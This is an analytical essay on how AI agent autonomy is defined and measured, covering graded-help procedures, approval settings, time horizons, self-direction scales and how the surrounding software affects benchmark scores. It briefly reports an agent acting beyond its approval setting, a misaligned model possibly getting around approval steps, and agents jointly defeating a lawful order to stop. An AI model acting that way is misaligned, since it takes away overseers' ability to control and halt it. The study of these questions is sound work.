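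1. They run the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, they rate it Level 5.
2. If it falls short, they run it again with the kind of help a Level 4 user gives, such as approvals and rejections. If that isn't enough, they add the advice of a Level 3 user, and so on down the scale. The user logs all the help given.
3. When the agent reaches T, they use the log to decide which level best describes the user's part.

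Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and T is 80%, so the agent must complete at least 40. It completes 31 alone, 37 when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 42 when the user also gives advice. The agent first passes in the third round, so it is at Level 3. If T were 60%, it would be at Level 5, and if T were 90%, the examiners would go on to test it at Level 2.

The full procedure takes a lot of work, since it needs five rounds to establish that an agent is at Level 1. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the examiners expect, then giving the agent less help if it passes and more if it fails.

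### Needing help and asking for it

This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends heavily on how capable the agent is. If the developer in the example installs a better model that completes 41 tasks alone, the agent moves from Level 3 to Level 5, even if the approval prompts and other controls stay the same. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues wanted to change this, but the first round of their own procedure is a capability benchmark.

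The trouble is clearest with a strong agent whose developer makes it ask permission before every action. It is Level 1 by Feng and colleagues' definitions, but nobody is there to give permission in the first round. If the examiners switch off the prompts so that the agent can run, it completes the tasks and they rate it Level 5. If they leave the prompts on, the result depends on what the agent does when nobody answers.

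Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. One AutoGen setting makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but the agent may continue without it after a delay if the developer has also set up an automatic reply. Such an agent could pass the first round and get a Level 5 rating, even though its developer built it to ask every time.

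If the agent waits instead, it fails the first round and passes the second, once a user starts approving its actions, which suggests Level 4. Feng and colleagues could reply that the third step corrects this mistake, because the log would contain a request before every action and the examiners could then move the agent to Level 1. That is a fair reply for an agent that waits, but it doesn't help with an agent that passed alone, since there is no user involvement to log.

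The procedure has the opposite problem with weak agents. An agent that never consults anyone and gives the user only an off switch is at Level 5 by design. If it fails the tasks alone, the examiners are supposed to give it more help, but it has no way to receive any, so it may never get a rating.

Feng and colleagues say an evaluation should measure the user involvement an agent requests, and also that it should find the minimum involvement the agent needs to pass. These two amounts may be nearly the same for an agent that asks only when it is stuck, but they differ for an agent that asks because its developer requires it to.

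A better defense would be that the procedure addresses a different question, namely how much autonomy an agent could handle. The least help an agent needs indicates the most autonomy it could handle at a given standard of success. Feng and colleagues want the procedure to help developers decide which level they could plausibly claim for an agent, and to help outsiders check such claims. Knowing the least help needed is useful for the first purpose, and is close to what Morris and colleagues mean by unlocking. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures something similar, and explicitly defines autonomy as a "capability boundary", the most complex class of tasks an agent can reliably finish without human help.

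Defining autonomy levels by the user's role works much less well for checking a claim about an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would be based on developers showing that an agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. To check that, an outsider has to see whether the agent stops when it could have continued successfully.

### Testing the behavior a developer designed

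A test of designed behavior would keep the user available from the first round. Whether or not the agent finishes the task, the examiners would record when it asks, whether it waits for an answer and whether it respects a refusal. They should include tasks the agent can easily complete, because if it asks for permission on those, it is unlikely to be asking because it needs help.

*DelegationBench* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the need for permission as a reason to ask even when the agent knows every relevant fact. It also found that models ask less often while acting than their own judgments suggest they should. Evaluations therefore can't rely only on a model's account of whether it would ask in a described situation.

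Existing tests of asking often measure something else. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives an agent a tool for questioning a simulated colleague and scores its questions. Precision is the share of questions that bear on a real obstacle, recall is the share of obstacles that the answers resolve, and the final score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If an agent asks ten questions and the only two relevant ones resolve both obstacles in a task, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, but its score is only about 0.33. This scoring makes sense for finding agents that ask good questions, but an agent that faithfully requested permission at every step would do badly.

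Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, came closer to measuring designed behavior. Their agents ran companies in a simulated supply chain, with prompts that assigned the user one of Feng and colleagues' five roles. Whenever an agent consulted the user, a simple program approved. The researchers could therefore count requests without the answers changing what the agents did. They computed

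autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate),

where the initiative rate is the share of tasks the agent created itself, the consultation rate is the share on which it consulted the user, and the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that created 15 of its 20 tasks and consulted the user on 4 would score 0.775. Success at the tasks does not enter the formula.

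Scores in Trumpler and colleagues' 240 runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were high and the mean was 0.83. They acknowledge that prompts may not fully control autonomy. A prompt that puts the user in charge only asks the model to defer, whereas an approval step in the software can stop it. The formula may also account for some of the clustering, since an agent that splits its starting goals into many small tasks gets a high initiative rate no matter how much it defers to the user. Because the simulated user never refused, the experiment could not show whether the agents would have obeyed a refusal.

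A simpler measure counts only the pauses built into the workflow. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents for chemistry, divides the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. A laboratory workflow with 40 such decisions and 10 mandatory checks has a rate of 0.25. Installing a better model would not change this rate, which is appropriate for a measure of designed autonomy. However, the measure omits the questions an agent chooses to ask and assumes that the checks work.

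An agent's permission settings don't always match its behavior. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested commercial agents on the same tasks under each available permission setting. Claude created an email draft without asking, although that action was set to "Needs approval", and did so again in a fresh session. Claude Cowork's warning implied that permission to delete files would end when a new task started, but the old task still had the permission when the researchers restarted it. An examiner who read only the settings would have rated both products as more restricted than they were.

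### Inspecting the code

Reading the code is another way to find out what a developer designed. Cihon and colleagues did this for AutoGen without running any agents. AutoGen's "human_input_mode" setting has three values. With "always", the agent seeks input after each step. With "terminate", it continues until it gets a command to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for a person once it has started. A strong agent set to "always" would count as closely supervised however well it could do the work alone. Assisted evaluation cannot guarantee that classification.

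Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. They rated human involvement, how freely the agents interact with one another, and how easily people can see what the system is doing, which all concern oversight. They also rated the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in. These determine the agent's possible impact, and Feng and colleagues would mostly count them as agency. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, which means their agents never consult the user.

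The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions available to the agent, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy preliminary check, but object that it does not capture how the user and agent interact. Cihon and colleagues' own examples support this objection. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work without human input, so finding a person in the program shows little about how much that person controls. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. Both have a human in the loop, and judging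 which is more autonomous requires knowing what each agent can do between approvals.

At Level 1, an inspector can look in the agent's code for a rule that blocks every action until the user approves it, then run the agent and refuse a few requests to see whether the rule holds. At Level 3, the code doesn't specify when the agent will consult its user, because much of that depends on the model's judgment. The inspector therefore needs many trial runs, and even then can only estimate how often the agent will consult its user in situations the trials did not cover.

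## Three things that autonomy can mean

People use the word "autonomy" for three things: a system's ability to work unaided, its permission to do so, and the independence it exercises in use. An inspector who reads an agent's code and refuses a few of its requests learns what the agent may do without asking, but she learns little about how long a job it could finish alone or how long its users actually leave it to work.

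The word "autonomy" was ambiguous before AI agents existed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that philosophers have understood it both as freedom from external constraints and as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. Changing whether an agent needs approval to act affects only its freedom, while giving it a better model affects only its capacity. Roboticists usually use the word to mean the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Feng and colleagues build on this definition but treat autonomy as a design choice rather than an ability.

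| Sense | Question it answers | A possible measure | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | What can the system finish without help? | time horizon | a new model, better surrounding software |
| Permission | What may it do without asking? | approval setting | a decision by the developer, company or user |
| Exercise | How long does it actually work without a person? | time between human inputs | the task, the user's habits, the limits on the system |

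### How long a task a system can finish alone

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The method, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps:

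1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it falls back on estimates or on times from quality checks.
2. It runs the model on each task six times without human help. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop.
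3. It fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)).

The constants a and b differ from model to model. A model has a 50% chance of success when t = e^(a/b), which is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

The hours measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. METR explicitly says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can run alone for eight hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. Short jobs do not add up to a long one, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems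 count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

In the 2025 paper, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the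 human times in the enlarged set of tasks are estimates.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying the human time by a given factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier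 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's original tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs that a program can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, they were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update included tasks that require judgment. Faisal reports that on one of them, designing an evaluation that METR could use, no model produced anything METR's staff thought good enough.

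A 50% chance of success is usually far too low for someone deciding what to leave to a system. An average also doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A company that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could leave those to it and keep the rest. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

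### Permission and exercise

Permission can't be measured in a natural unit like hours. Approval settings, such as the three modes in AutoGen or PegasusAI Studio, rank agents but don't measure how far apart they are. They also summarize a longer list of permissions. One agent may be allowed to edit files, required to ask before sending an email, and forbidden to make payments. Two companies that both describe their agents as needing approval may have very different lists.

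A company can measure independence in use by calculating from its logs how long an agent runs between human inputs, as Anthropic has done with its own usage records. These intervals need some interpretation. An agent that works several times faster than a person may finish a day of human work in an hour or two, while another spends the same time waiting for a program to finish. A user who clicks "approve" without reading starts a new interval, although she has controlled nothing. Counting the agent's actions between inputs, or estimating how long a person would have needed for them, would sometimes be more informative.

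A hypothetical coding agent at a bank can be autonomous to a different degree in each sense. In tests, its 50% time horizon is 40 hours. The bank lets it edit and test code in one repository for up to eight hours at a stretch, but requires approval before it releases anything to customers. The engineer who uses it sends it a message every ten minutes because she is still working out what she wants. A tester, a compliance officer and the engineer could therefore correctly give three different answers about how autonomous the agent is.

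Each answer can also change without the others. A better model might raise the horizon to 80 hours while the bank's limit and the engineer's habits stayed the same. If the bank cut its limit to one hour, the engineer would not notice, since she never lets the agent run that long. If a colleague took over the project and left the agent working through the night, its independence in use would rise from ten minutes to eight hours, even though the model and the rules had not changed.

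A system may be permitted more independence than it can handle, and it may exercise more than it is permitted. If the colleague's agent got stuck at midnight and spent the remaining hours making things worse, it would have exercised more independence than its ability justified. A system can also exceed its permission when the controls fail, as they did with Claude's unapproved email draft.

### Tools and reach

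Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, and leave open whether software has real intentions. In their terms, a rule about what an agent may do with its tools without approval affects its autonomy, while taking a tool away affects its agency. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it may have high autonomy because it runs all day in the background, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

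The distinction gives developers two ways to limit an agent, each with a different drawback. If the bank's agent needs approval to release code, a tired manager may approve a bad release. Giving the agent no means of releasing code prevents this, but the bank then loses the convenience of having the agent do it.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to the consequences of its actions, though. The calculator agent is harmless if its results go into a practice worksheet, but if they go straight into a machine that sets insulin doses, one wrong answer could kill someone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating is a better guide. Efficacy is one of the four properties they use to describe agents, along with autonomy, goal complexity and generality.

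The autonomy scale was adapted from the levels of driving automation. The "principal" is the person, group, or occasionally other AI system that directs the agent.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | acts only as the principal dictates | controls everything |
| A.1: Restricted | carries out a single automated task | directly oversees all the others |
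| A.2: Partial | carries out a range of automated tasks | stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3: Intermediate | does most tasks independently | gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | does all tasks independently in certain circumstances | keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: Full | does all tasks | nothing |

The levels mix ability with permission. An agent at A.3 relies on its principal for critical decisions, but this might be because it makes those decisions badly or because somebody told it to ask. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the levels to help determine what oversight an agent needs, but a level that partly reflects how much oversight the agent already has is an awkward guide to how much it should have. If a company responded to a high rating by adding supervision, the rating would fall, and the supervision would seem less necessary.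 A rating of ability alone would avoid this problem, because adding supervision would not change the rating.

Efficacy combines the agent's causal impact with the kind of environment it acts in. In a simulated environment, the agent acts inside a bounded space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, it affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, it acts directly on material objects, and the effects may be irreversible.

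| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained: few actions, or actions with small, local effects | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial and lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: close to full control of the environment | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the top row, each cell is the sum of a score for impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and a score for environment (0, 1 or 2). A robot with a small range of movements therefore gets the same E.3 as a program with complete control of a simulated world, which seems to rate the robot too high or the program too low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the values as rough guidance and say the weights may need adjusting, perhaps with speed, scale and reversibility added. They suggest measuring impact more exactly with "empowerment",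 a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Constrained impact would lie below 0.33, and comprehensive impact would begin at 0.67.

The columns leave out a large class of agents. To show why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that carries out transactions worth millions of dollars. The first belongs in the mediated column, but the second has no obvious place, because the market is not a simulation, no person carries out the trades, and no physical object moves. Most of today's office agents, which send emails, change databases and pay invoices, have no obvious place either. One could count their actions as physical because the effects are real and hard to reverse, but the definition refers to tangible objects.

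Goal complexity concerns how many steps and choices a goal involves, whether it breaks down into parts, and whether it changes along the way. Setting a country's interest rate is a more complex goal than turning off a light. The Waymo car scored low on generality. Together, the four ratings make up an "agentic profile". Generality and goal complexity are closer to capability than to permission, but efficacy depends a good deal on the tools and environment provided, so one underlying model can have several profiles.

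### Acting without being asked

All the measures so far start with a task that somebody has assigned. Presgraves objects that a system could do very well on them and still do nothing until a person gives it work. In this view, METR's horizons measure how much a system can accomplish once told to act alone, but not whether it would ever begin by itself.

Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale rates a system's autonomy on seven dimensions, which are thinking without a prompt, persistence of memory and identity over time, use of the environment, social initiative, creative work, self-awareness and forming goals. A rater scores each dimension as 0 (dormant), 1 (responsive), 2 (conditioned), 3 (contextual), 4 (self-directed) or 5 (sovereign). The system gets one score for periods when a user has engaged it and another, the "ambient" score, for periods when it is idle. Sending a daily digest that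 a user has scheduled earns an ambient score of at most 2, and responding suitably to an outside event earns a 3. To reach 4, the system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the rater removes every trigger.

The separate scores show a pattern that a single rating would hide. Claude Code, a programming agent, averaged 2.29 when engaged and 0.57 when idle, and everything it did while idle came from schedules that users had set up. ChatGPT scored 1.57 and 0.86. Only Presgraves's own system, a companion program called Airi, scored higher idle (3.86) than engaged (3.71). Airi runs on a timer, and its high idle scores depend on a rule that a timer doesn't count as a trigger if it only provides computing time and the system's internal state determines what happens next. Presgraves acknowledges that a rater who rejected this rule would cap the affected scores at 2. Every system except Airi was also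 scored from documents and product behavior, without long observation.

Self-direction of this kind differs from ability, permission and exercise. It is closest to propensity, because it concerns what a system tends to do when nobody has asked for anything. It could matter for safety, because a system that starts its own projects is harder to predict. But scores on this scale depend partly on human choices. A language model produces nothing until a program calls it, and the developer decides whether a program keeps calling it at night. Presgraves describes ChatGPT as a highly capable model in a reactive product. A developer who put the same model in a loop with a memory file and a general instruction to follow its interests might well raise its idle score, so the Idle-Gap Test partly measures the software around the model.

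### Why safety policies treat autonomy as a capability

Some AI developers list autonomy among the abilities that could make a model dangerous. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and according to Presgraves it no longer sets out a series of rising safety levels. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets risk thresholds for AI self-improvement, and treats long-range autonomy and autonomous replication (a system copying itself and keeping the copies running) as subjects for research.

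These policies are about ability. A developer wants to know before release whether a model could sustain a long project, copy itself to other computers or carry out AI research without help. The developer can't judge this from its own approval settings, because they would not bind everyone who might run the model. A thief who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it with no approval step, and a misaligned model might try to get around the step. The tester therefore has to give the model broad permissions inside a sealed environment and see what it manages to do.

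A threshold based on permission would also be easy to evade. A company whose model was about to cross it could add a confirmation prompt, report a lower autonomy level and release the same model. In such a policy, restricting permission makes more sense as a response to a worrying result. The bank's approval rule is a safeguard against what its agent can do, so counting it as a reduction in ability would hide why the rule exists.

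Presgraves complains that such policies address autonomy only at the point where it becomes dangerous. That is true, and it seems reasonable for a policy meant to prevent catastrophes, but it means a company can't use the policy to describe ordinary agents well below the threshold.

### Whether one number is enough

A scale that measures only permission still leaves out much of how agents differ. Two agents that both ask before consequential actions can differ in how long their tasks last, how many kinds of action they can take, how open their environment is, how much authority their user has delegated, and whether they can start other agents. A label such as "approver" would fit both an agent that renames files in a single folder and one that negotiates with suppliers by email for a month.

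Feng and colleagues' levels are especially awkward to apply to subagents because the definition lets the user be another AI system. If an agent runs with no human involvement and starts ten subagents that must each ask it before every action, each subagent is at Level 1, the most closely supervised level, although no person supervises any of them. Rating agents individually can also miss what they do as a group. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analyze a model in which agents with individually acceptable permissions can together defeat a lawful order to stop a program.

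Adding dimensions would fix some of this, but researchers do not agree on which to add. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four, and Presgraves uses seven, each scored twice. Lassiter and Bent use five: autonomy, interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behavior, and coherence over time. Longer lists also give raters more to disagree about, as Cihon and colleagues' raters did over the actions available to AutoGen agents. People also tend to average multiple scores. Presgraves does this but warns that the averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weight for every dimension, neither of which anyone has established.

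The great advantage of a short scale is that non-specialists can use it. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users of agents were unsure of their own role, and some did not understand when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. A label such as "you will have to approve payments" would have helped them, but a profile with fourteen scores probably would not have.

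The objection is therefore right about risk assessment but less persuasive about everyday use. A user mostly needs to know what the agent will do without asking her. An autonomy level can show this if it describes only what the agent is permitted to do, and tests measure its ability separately. An assessor needs both the level and the agent's reach, and much of this fits on one line. For the bank's coding agent, the line might be "approver; one code repository; eight hours at most; no subagents".

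## Whether autonomy can be chosen independently of capability

Recording what the bank's agent may do separately from what it can do makes sense only if one can change without the other. People who call autonomy "independent" of capability could mean any of three claims:

- The two ratings have different definitions, so measuring one does not measure the other.
- A developer can build any combination of the two.
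- The two do not move together in practice, so people leave capable systems alone no more often than weak ones.

Rating capability and autonomy separately requires defining them differently, since otherwise both ratings would record the same thing. Systems of a given capability must also be able to run at more than one autonomy level, or anyone could work out the autonomy level from the test scores. The separation still works if some combinations of capability and autonomy are impossible.

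Capability and autonomy can be rated separately even if the ratings are correlated. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but doctors record both height and weight because people of the same height differ in weight. Morris and colleagues write that their autonomy levels "are correlated with" the capability levels. If people choose autonomy levels sensibly, the two would be correlated, since a company has good reason to watch a weak system more closely. Feng and colleagues also accept that capability influences autonomy, and claim only that a developer can still choose the level of autonomy.

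### A greenhouse, a chess engine and an agent that always asks

A greenhouse controller that follows a few fixed rules, such as opening the vents when the air gets too hot and watering the beds when the soil is dry, may run all summer without anyone touching it. "Levels of AGI" would class it as an Emerging Narrow AI at best, and lists Tool, where a person fully controls the task, as the only autonomy level possible for such a system. Even if the controller isn't really autonomous, because its programmer made all the decisions in advance, it still runs without the grower present, and a moisture sensor that fails on Friday evening could leave the beds under water by Monday.

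The chess engine Stockfish is at the other extreme, since it plays better than any human. A player can use it to find her mistakes after a game and then decide for herself what to practice. It can also play a whole game against another engine without human involvement. Its capability is the same in both uses, so the example shows that autonomy can vary while capability stays fixed. It doesn't show that this matters, however, because an unsupervised chess engine can do no harm beyond the board.

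A strong general model that must ask before every action is a more important case, and it takes more of the user's time. If a job takes 300 actions and the user spends 20 seconds on each request, she spends 100 minutes approving them. She may also start approving requests without reading them, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

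A more capable model can also weaken an approval rule, even if nobody changes the rule. A junior accountant can check the entries of a model that is worse than she is at bookkeeping. If the company installs a model that is much better than she is, she still has to click "approve", but she may no longer be able to tell a bad entry from a clever one. The developer can therefore choose the setting freely, but how much control it gives depends partly on how capable the model is compared with the person checking it.

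### Where the ceiling comes from

None of these cases shows that every combination works. Capability seems to limit how much autonomy is workable, though not how much someone can enable. ExxonMobil's framework makes such a limit a company rule.

A simple calculation shows how the ceiling arises. Suppose a job has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability r, and one mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent, the chance that the system finishes the job unaided is

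P = rⁿ.

If the system gets each step right with probability r = 0.99, it finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. Suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps and has the system redo any bad stretch. Each stretch then takes about 1.1 attempts on average, so the 100-step job takes about 111 steps. If the person checks only at the end and has the system start again after a bad result, the average is about 273 steps. A little supervision can therefore make a mediocre system useful for a job that it does badly alone.

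The greenhouse controller succeeds even though it takes thousands of steps in a summer, which by this formula should make it fail. It succeeds partly because its designer could foresee nearly every situation and test the rules against them, which brings r very close to 1. Its mistakes also seldom ruin anything, because a vent that opens too early will close at the next reading. Thorough testing and recoverable mistakes are both easier to achieve when the task is narrow. In open-ended work, such as a company's purchasing, situations keep arising that nobody tested, and one unnoticed mistake can lead to several more.

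A single autonomy ceiling for a whole system therefore makes little sense. A company might safely leave a general model to sort invoices by date, but not to negotiate contracts. Because general systems have uneven abilities, an overall capability level is a poor guide to the ceiling on any one task. The ceiling also depends on how much failure the owner can tolerate. An error rate of 2% might be acceptable for tagging holiday photographs but not for filling prescriptions.

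### Knowing when to ask for help

An agent that knows when to stop and ask for help can work alone on the parts of a job it understands. This skill therefore raises the highest level of autonomy an agent can be given on many tasks. Morris and colleagues say that capability benchmarks should test for it, and that the higher autonomy levels in their framework probably require it.

A model's ability to notice missing information and ask for it can lag far behind its other skills. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, annotators took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled a few essential facts in each, such as how short a racing car's pit stop must be to count as "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3% when it had to notice the gaps and ask a simulated colleague about them. On the software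 tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the database tasks fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The models solved almost none of the incomplete tasks when they had nobody to ask, because the researchers deliberately kept only tasks that models could rarely solve by guessing.

An employer who writes complete instructions would care about the 90.7%, while one whose instructions are often vague would care about the 39.3%. Both figures measure capability, because both come from tests of what the model can do. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its improvement on one kind of task carried over to the other. An agent that asks good questions should be given more autonomy, even though it will interrupt its user more often than an agent that guesses.

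Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the deployment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes the case of one person overseeing several agents. An agent that lacks a fact can search the records again or ask the person, and a successful search leaves the person free to help the other agents. The right choice depends on how available the person is and what the other agents need. For an agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy is to count its failed searches and use two thresholds to decide whether to search again or ask.

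The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is always available, so an agent with an excellent score might still pester a manager who supervises twenty agents. Adapting to a busy manager would again be a capability, but to test it, an evaluator would first have to specify how busy the manager is and which tools the agent has. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 successfully asked about 61% of the gaps when it had tools to explore a database, but only 11% without them.

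### Testing the model or the whole system

Other abilities depend on tools too, so evaluators must decide what to test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. Three of them, including Morris, also worked on "Levels of AGI". The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

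Evaluators would give unpublished tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A profile of ten scores shows weaknesses that one overall level would hide. The scores are not comparable with the percentiles in "Levels of AGI", which are relative to adults skilled at the task.

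Burnell and colleagues do not include autonomy among their ten faculties, and they leave propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks, to separate study. They insist that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work it will do. So far, this is consistent with separating capability from autonomy.

Capability is hard to separate from autonomy if evaluators test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They argue that developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, that its parts may be hard to separate, and that a score for the bare model would not represent how the system performs in use. They acknowledge that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test of memory,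 because a system can look up the date of a battle online instead of recalling it. Burnell and colleagues say that the human comparison group should at least have the same tools.

Approval settings are often also part of the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven layers of a harness that developers should disclose, one of which covers permissions and the points where a person must approve. If capability belongs to the whole system, changing an autonomy setting changes the system that the evaluator rated. It may also change the score, since a person who approves each step might catch errors or slow the agent so much that it runs out of time.

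### How much the harness changes a score

Some of the largest effects of a harness come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A system's score on each level it completes is roughly the square of the ratio between the number of actions a typical person needs and the number the system takes, so a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite position to DeepMind's, that official scores should come from models without a harness, because a future AGI should not need help designed for a particular task. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness, which suggests that the harness supplied a strategy suited to some games and useless in others.

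More general help can also raise scores substantially. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, the official test discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long record. When the reasoning was kept and the record was summarized, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, told The Decoder that such settings are acceptable if they are available to everyone and testers report the settings and the cost.

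The organizers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark now report two scores. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best result was 62.7% with a standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

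The effects on coding benchmarks are usually smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 100 programming tasks with three harnesses. The minimal harness had no way to recover from errors, the improved one managed the model's memory and retried failed actions, and the full one also checked each step and could undo mistakes.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
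| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first with one of the harnesses. But Zhang and colleagues chose models of similar ability and a minimal harness, so the comparison favors their thesis that the harness often matters more than the model. With 100 tasks run twice each, some of the changes in ranking may also be due to chance.

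Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found much smaller differences when they ran three other models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Scores varied between harnesses by about 1 point for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. However, the two stronger models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for improvement. Of the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in its worst harness and 32 in its best. The harness had more effect on cost, and Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another.

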